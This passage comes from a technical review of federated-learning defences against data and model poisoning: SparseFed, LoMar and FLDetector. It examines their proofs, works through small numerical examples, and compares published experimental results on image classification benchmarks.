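Steps 2 to 5 need only the total of the clipped updates, so they can run under secure aggregation. For step 1, clients could clip their own updates and prove to the server that they had done so.

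Panda and colleagues sketch such a proof. Each client commits cryptographically to its update and computes the sum of its squared entries inside a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation is correct without revealing the update. A second proof shows that the sum lies between 0 and $L^2$. They estimate that the first proof would take a recent phone less than thirty seconds. For 100 clients, the second kind would take up about 1 MB in total, and the server could check it in about 2 milliseconds. They describe the protocol only informally and leave a full version to future work. (In this version the server does turn some clients away, namely those that can't prove their update is short enough. An attacker would simply send P already clipped.)

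Many deployments need to keep uploads small, but in basic SparseFed every client sends a full update. Panda and colleagues also tested a variant in which clients send compressed summaries, from which the server can approximately recover the largest coordinates of the sum of the updates. This variant cut communication by a factor of ten and still limited the attack.

### How far can poisoning move the final model?

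Krum's guarantee limits the error in a single round. Panda and colleagues wanted to limit the effect on the finished model, because a small error in an early round changes every later gradient and can grow. They use a certified radius $R$, an upper bound on the distance between the poisoned model and the model that the same training would have produced without attackers. The distance is measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences over all parameters. A small enough radius would also protect against a fairness attack, since two nearly identical models treat groups nearly the same.

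Let $D_t$ be the distance between the two models after round $t$. Assume that when the models are $D$ apart, each coordinate of their gradients differs by at most $cD$. Without sparsification there are $d$ coordinates, so the gradients differ by up to $dcD$ in total. With sparsification the server changes $k$ parameters in each model, possibly different ones, so at most $2k$ coordinates count. This gives

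$$D_t \;\le\; (1 + 2kc\,\lambda_t)\,D_{t-1} + \lambda_t(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ limits the L1 norm of what the attackers add to the average, and $\gamma$ limits the difference between the average update and what the server actually applies. Writing $\Lambda$ for the sum of all the learning rates, Panda and colleagues arrive at these radii:

$$R_{\text{plain}} = \Lambda(1 + dc)^{\Lambda}\rho, \qquad R_{\text{sparse}} = \Lambda(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda}(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

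The SparseFed paper calculates $c = 1/4$ for a network with one layer. Deeper networks will have a different $c$, but this value is good enough for an illustration. With $\Lambda = 10$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the growth factor $(1 + 2kc)^\Lambda$ is $501^{10}$, or about $10^{27}$. Without sparsification, the factor for a model with 6.57 million parameters is about $10^{62}$. Sparsification improves the bound by 35 orders of magnitude, but the bound is still too large to be useful for a real model. The CIFAR-10 runs had a $\Lambda$ of roughly 240, which makes both factors far larger.

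The closed formulas are also too small for realistic learning rates. The last step of the proof replaces $1 + 2kc\lambda_t$ with $(1 + 2kc)^{\lambda_t}$, which is valid only if $\lambda_t$ is at least 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, the peak in the CIFAR-10 runs, this step replaces 101 with about 3.5. Fifty rounds at that rate also give $\Lambda = 10$, but applying the inequality round by round produces growth factors of about $10^{100}$ with sparsification and $10^{276}$ without. Sparsification still lowers the bound, but the bound is even further from being usable.

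The theorem also doesn't match the defence, because it assumes a limit on the L1 norm of the poison, whereas clipping limits the L2 norm. Panda and colleagues set $\rho = pL$, where $p$ is the share of malicious clients, which gives 0.1 for 2% malicious clients and $L = 5$. The L1 norm of a vector can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times its L2 norm, a factor of about 2,560 here, so the correct $\rho$ could be as high as 256. Their formula for $\gamma$ makes the term $2\gamma$ about 51,000 if the top $k$ coordinates hold half of the total L1 mass, and the bound then allows for far more drift from sparsification than from the attack.

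The measured distances between the poisoned and clean models are more informative. On CIFAR-10 the distance was 31,000 with SparseFed and 73,000 with clipping alone. Part of that reduction may have little to do with the attack, because two models can differ less when the server changes fewer of their parameters.

### The 2021 experiments

Most earlier tests of poisoning had used at most 100 clients. Panda and colleagues simulated many more, with 100 taking part in each round and 2% of all clients compromised, so a typical round included two attackers. They report 100,000 clients in the main text, but 10,000 for CIFAR-10 in the appendix, with five images each. The appendix figure better fits the dataset's 50,000 training images. Each client held images from only one class, an extreme form of non-i.i.d. data.

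The attackers picked 500 test images and gave each a random wrong label. They trained their updates to make the model produce those labels while staying within the clipping limit, and all attackers in a round sent the same update. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, 1,000 of the 35,000 clients were malicious and tried to make the model read every 7 as a 1. Attack accuracy is the share of target images that the model labeled as the attackers intended.

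| Dataset | Clipping alone | SparseFed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 2.2% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 2.86% |

Some of these successes are ordinary classification errors. If an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model got 20% of images wrong and its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, it would give the attacker's random label to about 2% of all images. A success rate of 4.6% is therefore close to no effect.

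A low attack accuracy can also mean that the model has hardly learned anything. When Panda and colleagues used clipping without momentum, attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again 4.6%, but the model classified only 53% of ordinary test images correctly. Judging SparseFed therefore also requires knowing how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Panda and colleagues write in the introduction that the loss is at most 1%, but they measured the following on CIFAR-10 without attackers:

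| Defence | Test accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | – |
| Clipping alone | 88.0% | 2.0 |
| SparseFed, $k$ = 50,000 | 87.0% | 3.0 |
| SparseFed, $k$ = 5,000 | 83.2% | 6.8 |
| SparseFed, $k$ = 1,000 | 79.8% | 10.2 |

The 1% claim holds only for $k = 50{,}000$, and only relative to clipping, not to no defence. Krum failed to converge in the same setting. The main text gives $k = 1{,}000$ for CIFAR-10, and the appendix gives 5,000 for most experiments, so the attack accuracy of 4.6% probably corresponds to a loss of 7 to 10 points. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, lists the 4.6% next to the 3-point loss and describes the loss as small, which seems to combine results from different settings.

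SparseFed's robustness also depends on the settings. In a further CIFAR-10 experiment in the appendix, with 10,000 clients and again 2% attackers, attack accuracy was 25.6% under SparseFed and 100% under clipping. The SparseFed rate is more than five times the headline figure.

SparseFed may not reduce accuracy when there are fewer clients and their data differ less. *A3FL* (2023), a paper on backdoor attacks, trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, whose data overlapped much more. Without an attack, accuracy was 92.60% with SparseFed and 92.29% with no defence.

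### Attacks built with SparseFed in mind, and later ones

Panda and colleagues also tested attackers who know in advance which $k$ coordinates the server will apply, which is more than real attackers could know. These attackers put their whole update on those coordinates and did only negligibly better than before. This is good evidence that knowing the top $k$ isn't enough to defeat SparseFed. But the attackers aimed at the current round's top $k$ and didn't try to build up a push in the memory, so the test doesn't cover the weakness in the seven-client case.

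*Neurotoxin* (2022), which Panda co-wrote, comes closer to covering it. Its attack avoids the coordinates that honest clients change most, so that later honest updates don't erase the backdoor. SparseFed weakened this attack, "but not entirely", on a next-word prediction task with Reddit text. It ought to be an ideal defence, because it applies only the largest coordinates. Its memory may be why the attack partly survived, since repeated malicious changes can accumulate undisturbed in coordinates that honest clients leave alone.

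Independent tests were less favourable. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that flips the signs of a small share of parameters that matter little to the main task, then trains the backdoor on top. With four malicious clients out of 20, after 100 rounds under SparseFed, the backdoor worked on 99.75% of CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger and 82.77% of those from Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the attack's changes aren't necessarily small, so sparsification can't remove all of them.

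A malicious share of 20% is ten times what Panda and colleagues allowed, which accounts for some of the difference. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a smaller share, with only two malicious clients among 2,000 and at most one among the ten in a round. Its attack trains a second network to generate a faint trigger for each image, so that the model's internal features for the altered image resemble those of the attacker's target class. The model can then reuse what it has learned about that class, so the poisoned update needs few unusual changes. On Tiny-ImageNet with SparseFed, this backdoor reached 90% by round 150, while Neurotoxin's fluctuated between 22% and 36%.

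Qiao and colleagues think their attack succeeds because it tends to change the same coordinates as honest updates. The top-$k$ step then applies the poison together with the honest changes, and the attacker doesn't have to make those coordinates large because honest clients already have. A fairness attack can work in the same way, since it involves ordinary inputs that honest clients also train on. One such attack, EAB-FL, remained effective against SparseFed.

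## How does LoMar compare an update with its nearest neighbours?

LoMar (Local Malicious Factor) compares an update only with the few closest to it, and rejects the client if the area around its update is unusually sparse. Krum, by contrast, adds up an update's distances to most of the other updates, and SparseFed limits the update's length. Li, Qu and colleagues (2021) designed LoMar for attacks that stay close to honest updates, as Q does in the seven-client case.

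### Two meanings of "local"

Li and colleagues argue that earlier defences fail because they look for a global anomaly, an update that is far from all the others. In their example, attackers train a digit classifier on images of 7s labelled as 1s. The classifier is a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with 785 parameters for each of the ten digits. The false labels mainly affect the parameters for 7 and 1, a fifth of the total. A distance over all 7,850 parameters also includes ordinary noise from the other eight digits, which can hide the attack. LoMar therefore scores the parameters for each output label separately.

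LoMar's comparison with nearest neighbours comes from an earlier, general method for finding outliers that Tang and He (2016) developed in *A Local Density-Based Approach for Local Outlier Detection*. They point out that real data often forms several clusters and that a single density estimate for the whole set can miss an outlier near one of them. Suppose one group of clients sends updates about 0.01 apart and another sends updates about 1 apart. An update 0.2 away from the first group is unusual for that group, but it would be within a distance limit loose enough for the second.

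### Phase I: a score for each client

LoMar uses kernel density estimation, which produces a smooth estimate of how densely points are packed at each location. The method centres a small hill on every point, then averages the heights of all the hills at a given location to estimate the density there. The bandwidth, $h$, controls the width of the hills.

The server scores client $i$ in four steps:

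1. Find the $k$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$ in L2 distance. Call this set $N_i$.
2. For each output label $r$, take only the parameters $\Delta_i^r$ that belong to that label and estimate the density at that point from the $k$ neighbours:

$$q_r(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,h}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Delta_i^r - \Delta_j^r\rVert_2}{2h}\right)$$

3. Divide the neighbours' average density by the update's own density:

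$$F_r(i) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_i} q_r(j)}{q_r(i)}$$

4. Multiply the ratios for all the labels to get the client's score, $F(i) = \prod_r F_r(i)$.

If $F$ is about 1, the update is about as close to other updates as its neighbours are. If $F$ is far above 1, its neighbours are much closer to other updates than it is.

Assigning parameters to labels is easy in logistic regression, but in a deep network most parameters serve every label, and Li and colleagues don't explain in their main text how to divide these. They also leave the choice of bandwidth to the user. They cite Tang and He for the claim that finding the neighbours takes time proportional to the number of clients, but Tang and He give quadratic time for the simple method and $N \log N$ time with a faster search structure.

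### Phase II: a threshold

The server then compares $F$ with a threshold $\varepsilon$, drops the clients on the wrong side of it, and adds up the remaining updates with their FedAvg weights. Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon = \min\{1, \varepsilon_m\}$, where $\varepsilon_m$ comes from a bound on the chance of flagging an honest client by mistake:

$$\Pr(F(i) > \varepsilon_m) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{4\pi(\varepsilon_m - 1)^2 (k+1)^2\, h}{k\,(2k + \varepsilon_m + 1)^2\, V^2}\right)$$

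Here $V$ is the volume of the region that the neighbours occupy. The proof, in an appendix to the preprint *LoMar* (2022), works only if $\varepsilon_m$ is greater than 1. The minimum of 1 and $\varepsilon_m$ is then 1, and a threshold of 1 makes the exponent zero, so the theorem shows only that the false alarm rate is at most 100%. Higher thresholds don't necessarily lower the bound much. With $k = 400$, $h = 0.1$, $V = 1$ and a threshold of 2, it is still 99.9%.

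The bound closely resembles one that Tang and He proved for their own score. Their density estimate includes a hill for the point itself, which is where the $k + 1$ comes from. LoMar's estimate does not, so it isn't clear that the bound carries over.

A second theorem is meant to justify a threshold of 1. It states that the score of an honest update tends to 1 as the number of clients grows, and Li and colleagues conclude that 1 marks the boundary of the honest updates. Tang and He proved a similar limit but concluded that a point scoring about 1 is normal. Their reading seems right, because if honest scores scatter around 1, a threshold of 1 could flag around half of the honest clients.

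Tang and He prefer to rank the scores and inspect the highest ones. Lowering a fixed cut-off to catch more malicious clients also flags more honest ones. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) notes this trade-off for a closely related score, the local outlier factor.

### LoMar on the seven clients

The example treats the whole update as belonging to one label, with $k = 3$, $h = 0.1$ and equal FedAvg weights. The kernel's constant factor cancels in the ratio, so it can be left out. Ties in distance go to the client listed first. The server drops any client with $F$ above 1.

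| Client | F with P | F with Q |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| h2 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| h3 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| h4 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| h5 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| h6 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| seventh client | about 300 billion | 0.98 |

P's score is enormous because the density falls exponentially with distance and P is more than 5 away from its nearest neighbour. With the extra hill that Tang and He use, P would score about 2.0 and the next highest client 1.12, so P would still stand out, but by much less.

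The server also drops four of the six honest clients when P is present. P is too far away to be among any honest client's nearest neighbours, so the honest scores are the same as they would be with no attacker. Six clients are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but the result fits the argument that 1 is the middle of the range of honest scores.

Q scores 0.98 and stays in. Its three neighbours are h1, h4 and h5, and on average they are in slightly emptier surroundings than Q is. As under Krum, Q also helps h1, whose score falls from 1.02 to 0.87, so the server keeps it. The server drops h3, h4, h5 and h6. (h3 would survive if its ties were broken differently, but the other three wouldn't.)

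The three remaining updates average (0.97, 0.13), which moves the gap coordinate more than twice as far as FedAvg does. However, the aggregation formula as printed doesn't rescale the weights after dropping clients, so each update keeps its weight of 1/7 and the result is (0.41, 0.057). This moves the gap coordinate as far as FedAvg does but makes less than half as much progress on accuracy.

Q narrowly avoids removal because the density formula uses the plain distance. A Gaussian kernel would use the squared distance, as the preprint's proof does. With squared distances, Q scores 1.03 and the server drops it, along with h4, h5 and h6. With either distance, h5 and h6 score higher than Q, so no threshold can remove Q without also removing these two honest clients.

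### Which way round is the score?

Li and colleagues contradict themselves about whether a high score indicates a clean or a poisoned update. The formula for $F$ gives an isolated update a high score, because the update's low density is in the denominator. In the false alarm theorem, they also count a score above the threshold as an accusation. But the algorithm for the second phase keeps a client if $F \ge \varepsilon$ and drops it otherwise. In the accompanying text, they call the kept clients clean and describe updates with a higher $F$ as closer to the centre of their neighbourhood.

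A programmer who followed the formula and the algorithm literally would build a defence that keeps P. In the seven-client case, the server would accept P, h1, h4, h5 and h6 and drop h2 and h3, the two honest clients with the most crowded neighbourhoods. The average would be (0.2, 0.84), worse than FedAvg's (0.43, 0.59).

The accepted journal manuscript has the same contradiction as the preprint. The simplest fix is to invert the ratio, putting the update's own density in the numerator. High scores would then be good, as the algorithm requires, and with a threshold of 1 the server would make the same decisions as in the table above. The results of a threshold test in an appendix to *LoMar* also fit the rule that keeps high scores, so the code may have used the inverted ratio.

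The step that multiplies the labels' ratios has a separate problem. Li and colleagues first define the overall score as a ratio of joint densities, where each neighbour's joint density is the product of its densities for all the labels. They then equate this with the product of the per-label ratios:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\prod_r q_r(j)}{\prod_r q_r(i)} \;=\; \prod_r \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} q_r(j)}{q_r(i)}$$

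The left side averages products and the right side multiplies averages, and these generally differ. For example, suppose there are two labels and two neighbours, and the update's own density is 1 for both labels. If one neighbour has densities 1.5 and 0.5 and the other has 0.5 and 1.5, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 1. If one neighbour has 1.5 for both labels and the other has 0.5 for both, the left side is 1.25 and the right side is still 1. With a threshold of 1, differences of this size can change whether LoMar keeps a client.

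Multiplying the ratios also undermines the purpose of inspecting each label separately. An attacker with a ratio of 2 on the attacked label needs ratios of only 0.92 on nine others to bring the product down to 0.94. An honest client that is slightly isolated on every label can get a much higher product, since a ratio of 1.05 on each of 50 labels gives 11.5.

### Two copies of a loud update

A local test can also fail when malicious clients are each other's neighbours. Suppose two malicious clients join the six honest ones and both send P. With $k = 3$, each copy of P has the other copy at distance zero and two honest clients far away as its neighbours. The zero distance alone gives each copy a density of 1/3 (without the constant factor), slightly more than its neighbours' average density. Each copy scores 0.95, so the server keeps both.

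The honest updates' scores don't change, so the server accepts h2, h3 and the two copies, and their average is (−1.0, 1.98). FedAvg would have produced (0, 1.01). The copies don't need to be identical, since two updates 0.01 apart would still score 0.98.

This follows from the formulas, not from an experiment. A server could look for near-duplicates, or use a much larger bandwidth so that honest updates look dense as well. Increasing $k$ doesn't reliably help, because two copies can remain denser than their honest neighbours. Li and colleagues assume at most $0.4N$ attackers for $N$ honest clients and cap $k$ at the same number.

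### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested LoMar on four datasets. They used logistic regression for MNIST, for KDD (records of network intrusions) and for a small set of Amazon reviews, and SqueezeNet, a compact neural network, for photographs of faces from VGGFace2. In the MNIST runs, 100 malicious clients who had relabelled 7s as 1s joined 1,000 honest ones. The honest clients had i.i.d. data. (Other runs varied how unbalanced the clients' data was.)

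| Defence on MNIST | Overall accuracy | Target-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoMar | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| FoolsGold | 0.783 | 0.911 |
| FoolsGold and Krum | 0.812 | 0.996 |
| Median | 0.655 | 0.925 |
| Krum | 0.883 | 0.051 |
| None | 0.884 | 0.078 |
| None, no attack | 0.931 | 0.982 |

FoolsGold penalises clients according to the angles between their updates, and the median rule takes the middle value of each parameter. On both measures, LoMar came close to the results obtained without an attack. Results were similar on the other two tabular datasets, where target-label accuracy was 0.015 without a defence and about 0.99 with LoMar.

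The comparison with Krum is less informative than it looks, because the version Li and colleagues describe is closer to Multi-Krum. It removes roughly as many clients as there are attackers and uses the rest. Its accuracy is almost the same as with no defence, so it evidently kept most of the poisoned updates. The median's result is also suspicious. The median should be close to the mean when honest clients have similar data, but its overall accuracy is 28 points below the unattacked model's.

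LoMar's advantage was much smaller on the only neural network tested. On VGGFace2, its target-label accuracy was 0.839, compared with 0.831 for FoolsGold and Krum together and 0.789 without a defence. The attack did little damage there even without a defence. When four pairs of MNIST digits were attacked at once, LoMar had the best overall accuracy, 88.5% compared with 70.5% without a defence, although FoolsGold did better on some digits.

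Li and colleagues also plotted how many malicious clients each method catches against how many honest ones it flags, at every possible threshold. LoMar came first on MNIST and VGGFace2 and second on the other two datasets. If the code had used the score the wrong way round, LoMar would have done worse than chance, so the code must have been consistent even if the text isn't. The plots don't show whether 1 is a good threshold.

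In a harder test, reported in an appendix to the preprint, malicious clients multiplied their updates by ten. At the highest malicious ratio, 0.4, LoMar reached 77.2% overall and 63.3% on the target label. (The manuscript's set-up defines this ratio as the share of false labels in a malicious client's data, but its results describe it as the share of malicious clients.) A quiet attacker would avoid boosting because it makes an update stand out. Q multiplied by ten would be (10, 3), almost nine times as long as the longest honest update, and its score would be even more extreme than P's. This test therefore gives no evidence about attackers who stay within the honest range.

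### Later tests by other researchers

*Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) compared LoMar with several other defences on CIFAR-10. Forty clients trained ResNet18, a standard image network, and the malicious ones poisoned their training data.

| Malicious clients | LoMar | Krum | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.8% |
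| 30% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 69.3% |
| 40% | 63.3% | 49.9% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 41.3% | 38.3% | 10.8% |

LoMar didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack. That doesn't show that it kept all the honest clients, because a model can often stay accurate without half of its updates in a round. With attackers, LoMar was much more accurate than FedAvg throughout and clearly more accurate than Krum at 40%, but it lost over half its accuracy at 50%, which is beyond the limit that Li and colleagues assume. The 2024 paper attributes the drop to poor scoring when many of the updates are malicious. One possible reason is that poisoned updates are then one another's nearest neighbours, as the two copies of P are.

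In a more recent test, the closest to the case of Q, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) measured how often several detectors correctly classify a client as honest or malicious. For this test, reported in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, they trained a small image network on FEMNIST with 30 clients. LoMar was nearly perfect against three of the six attacks. Against LIE, which makes only small changes to evade detection, its detection accuracy was between about 0.50 and 0.72, and the final model's accuracy collapsed.

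If 10% of clients are malicious, a detector that never flags anyone is right 90% of the time, so LoMar's accuracy of 0.72 against LIE is worse than flagging no one. LoMar misclassified 28% of the clients, and at most 10% can have been missed attackers, so it must have flagged at least a fifth of the honest clients by mistake. LIE isn't always this effective, since LoMar detected it perfectly on Sentiment140, a set of tweets.

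Averaged over all attacks, shares of malicious clients and three datasets, LoMar lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy relative to FedAvg without an attack. Krum lost 4.1, though Lesaignoux and colleagues gave it the true number of malicious clients, and the median lost 2.8. LoMar's results also varied far more than those of Krum or the median, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points, because it did well against some attacks and failed completely against others. EAB-FL, which targets fairness unlike these attacks, also remained effective against LoMar.

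## How does FLDetector use a client's past updates?

Q passes LoMar because the server compares it only with the other updates sent in the same round. With FLDetector, the server uses each client's past updates to predict its next one, and removes clients whose updates repeatedly fail to match the predictions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022) intended FLDetector as a first line of defence. Once it has removed most of the malicious clients, a robust aggregation rule such as the median only has to handle the few that remain.

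### What an honest client should send next

Suppose each client computes the gradient of its loss on all its data and sends that as its update, $g_i^t$. When the shared model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, an honest client's gradient changes too, and the curvature of its loss determines by how much. With many parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. The new gradient is

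$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H_i^t$ is client $i$'s Hessian averaged along the straight line between the two models. This is exact if the loss is smooth. It holds only roughly for a client that trains on random batches or makes several local passes, so honest clients will miss the prediction by some amount as well.

A simpler version of this test already existed. *Zeno++* (2019) describes Kardam, a 2018 filter that tracks how sharply each worker's gradient changes as the model moves. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) gives the formula for this quantity, the empirical Lipschitz coefficient:

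$$\frac{\lVert g_i^t - g_i^{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert}$$

A gradient that changes a lot while the model changes little gets a high coefficient. The coefficient measures only the size of the change, whereas FLDetector also predicts the change's direction.

### One Hessian for every client

The prediction needs only the product of the Hessian and one vector, the latest change in the model. L-BFGS, a standard optimization method, can estimate this product from how gradients changed in earlier rounds. The server has no data from which to compute the full Hessian, and it couldn't store it either. For the 1.66-million-parameter classifier from the FedAvg experiments, the Hessian has about 2.8 trillion entries.

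For each of the previous $N$ rounds, the server keeps the change in the shared model, $s_r = w_r - w_{r-1}$, and the change in the aggregated update, $y_r = g^r - g^{r-1}$. Put these in the columns of two matrices, $S$ and $Y$. The estimated product for any vector $v$ is then

$$\hat H v = \sigma v - \begin{bmatrix} Y & \sigma S \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} -D & T^\top \\ T & \sigma S^\top S \end{bmatrix}^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} Y^\top v \\ \sigma S^\top v \end{bmatrix}$$

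Here $\sigma$ is $y^\top s / s^\top s$ for the latest stored round, $D$ is the diagonal of $S^\top Y$, and $T$ is the part of $S^\top Y$ below the diagonal. The term $\sigma v$ is an estimate based on equal curvature in every direction, and the other terms correct this estimate in the directions that the stored rounds cover. With $N = 10$, the matrix to invert is 20 by 20, so the calculation takes little compute. *DeltaGrad* (2020), a paper on retraining models quickly, uses a nearly identical routine.

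Because the $y_r$ come from aggregated updates, the server ends up with one estimate $\hat H$ for all clients. Its prediction for client $i$ is

$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

So the starting point is the client's own last update, but the expected change depends on what clients have been sending on average.

### From prediction errors to a restart

The server measures the L2 distance between prediction and update, $d_i^t = \lVert \hat g_i^t - g_i^t \rVert_2$, and divides it by the sum of all the clients' distances in that round. A client's suspicious score is the average of these shares over the last ten rounds:

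$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \frac{d_i^{\,t-r}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,t-r}}, \qquad N = 10$$

Without the division, rounds in which the model moved a long way would dominate the average. The division also makes the scores always add up to 1. With 100 clients, the mean score is 0.01 whether or not anyone is attacking, so the server has to look at how the scores are distributed.

It first checks whether they form more than one cluster, using the gap statistic. The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, splits them into $k$ clusters, and adds up the squared distances of the scores from their cluster's mean. Call this sum $V_k$. It does the same with random points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compares the two on a log scale:

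$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \log V_k^{\text{random}} - \log V_k$$

A large gap means the real scores are much more tightly clustered than random points. The server chooses the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the gap for $k+1$, allowing for sampling error. Suppose 72 clients have rescaled scores around 0.1 and 28 have scores around 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. Then Gap(1) is about −0.5 and Gap(2) is about 2.1, so one cluster describes the scores poorly.

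If the scores form one cluster, the server detects no attack and training continues. If they form more than one, the server runs k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the clients into exactly two clusters. It labels the clients in the cluster with the higher average score malicious, removes them, and restarts training with the rest.

This makes a false positive more harmful than it is under Krum or LoMar, where an honest client left out of one round can still contribute in the next, because FLDetector removes the client permanently. The restart also discards all the training so far. *FedRecover* (2022) instead uses the server's stored history to repair the poisoned model, which takes less computation than training a new one.

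### Three clients and one parameter

A model with a single parameter $w$ shows what the test can detect. An honest client has the loss $(w-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$ and has gradient $w - 1$. A biased client has the loss $(w-1.2)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w = 1.2$. A third client reverses the sign of the honest gradient and sends $1 - w$.

Suppose the server's estimated Hessian is 1, which is correct for the first two clients, and the model moves from 0 to 0.5.

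| Client | Sent at w = 0 | Predicted at w = 0.5 | Sent at w = 0.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Biased | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The server predicts the honest and biased clients' updates exactly. Its prediction for the third client's update is off by 1.0, which is twice the distance the model moved.

In this example, FLDetector can distinguish the reversed client only because its prediction uses the Hessian. All three gradients change by 0.5, so Kardam's coefficient is 1 for each of them and can't separate them. A server that predicted the same gradient as last time would be wrong by 0.5 for every client. The server also has to use one Hessian for all clients. The reversed client's gradient always falls by exactly as much as $w$ rises, so if the server estimated a separate Hessian for each client, it would get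 −1 for this one and predict its gradient exactly.

A real server would have to estimate the Hessian from these same clients. Their average gradient is $(w - 1.2)/3$, which gives an estimate of 1/3 instead of 1. The errors are 0.33 each for the honest and biased clients and 0.67 for the reversed one. The reversed client still has the highest score, but the attack has also made the honest client look less consistent.

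### Steady bias

The biased client gets the same score as the honest one in both versions of the example, yet it pulls the model away from where the honest client would take it. If the server averages only these two clients' updates, the model settles at 1.1. FLDetector looks for updates that don't change as expected from round to round, so a client that steadily follows a smooth but biased objective can look consistent. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, although Meerza and Liu found that FLDetector failed to detect their fairness attack.

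The same reasoning applies to the fairness attack of Kasyap and colleagues, in which a malicious client minimizes $\ell(w) - \lambda M(w)$, the ordinary loss minus a multiple of the gap between groups. If $M$ is a smooth stand-in for the gap and $\delta$ is the model's latest movement, the client's gradient changes by about $(H_\ell - \lambda H_M)\,\delta$, where $H_\ell$ and $H_M$ are the Hessians of $\ell$ and $M$. The attack can therefore add at most about $\lambda \lVert H_M \delta \rVert$ to the prediction error. The slope of $M$ causes the harm by pushing the model towards a wider gap in every round, but it cancels out when the server compares one round with the next. Only the change in slope remains, so the attack would add no error if $M$ were linear.

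Starting the attack would cause one large error, because the slope term appears all at once. But if the attack starts in round 30, that error is no longer in the ten-round average by round 40.

FLDetector can also miss an attacker whose update is much larger than the honest ones. In the seven-client case, suppose that after each round, each coordinate of every honest update falls by a tenth of the model's movement on that coordinate. With P = (−3, 4) included, FedAvg moves the model by (0.43, 0.59). If the attacker sends exactly P again, the error is about 0.06 for P and 0.01 for each honest update, so P stands out with half of the total error. But the attacker can avoid this by changing P by the same small amount as the honest updates, (−0.04, −0.06). The server then predicts all seven updates exactly, even though P is still about five times as long as an honest update. Even an unchanged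 P might go unnoticed if the honest clients train on random batches that shift their updates by 0.1 or so between rounds.

Clipping or Krum would easily handle this P, which is a good reason to pair FLDetector with a robust aggregation rule. Neither would help much with Q, which can pass FLDetector in the same way.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Zhang and colleagues proved that a malicious client has a higher expected suspicious score than an honest one, under these assumptions:

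- The clients have i.i.d. data.
- The server aggregates with FedAvg.
- Each client's gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance the model moves.
- The learning rate is below $1/((N+2)K)$, which is $1/(12K)$ for $N = 10$.
- Every malicious client sends its true gradient with the sign reversed, in every round.

The proof in *FLDetector* (2022) doesn't quite match the last assumption. It treats the malicious client's previous update as honest, as if the client had only just started to reverse its gradients, which makes the error much larger. If the model in the one-parameter example moves from 0 to 0.05, the server predicts −0.95 and receives 0.95, an error of 1.9. If the client had instead reversed every gradient, its previous update would have been 1.0, so the server would predict 1.05 and the error would be only 0.1.

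The conclusion can still hold for steady reversal, for a different reason. Suppose all clients have the same quadratic loss, with Hessian $H$, and a share $p$ of them reverse their gradients. The average gradient then changes only $1 - 2p$ times as fast as an honest one, so a server that recovers this rate accurately gets $\hat H \delta = (1-2p) H\delta$. The errors are

$$\text{honest: } 2p\,\lVert H\delta \rVert, \qquad \text{reversed: } 2(1-p)\,\lVert H\delta \rVert$$

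With 28% malicious clients, the reversed clients' errors are about 2.6 times as large as the honest clients'. At 50% the errors are equal, and above 50% the honest clients have the higher scores.

Even with a repaired proof, the theorem would not cover a client like the biased one, because it addresses only one attack, the reversal of the whole gradient, which changes the sign of the curvature that the server observes. The i.i.d. assumption also matters, because honest clients whose losses curve differently from the average send updates that deviate from predictions based on the shared curvature estimate. In the one-parameter model, an honest client with the loss $3(w-1)^2/2$ has a Hessian of 3. If the server estimates 1, the client's prediction error is twice the model's movement, the same as the reversed client's.

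### The 2022 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST against several model poisoning attacks, none of them aimed at fairness. By default, 28% of the clients were malicious. The server started checking for malicious clients in round 50, so it already had a full ten-round window.

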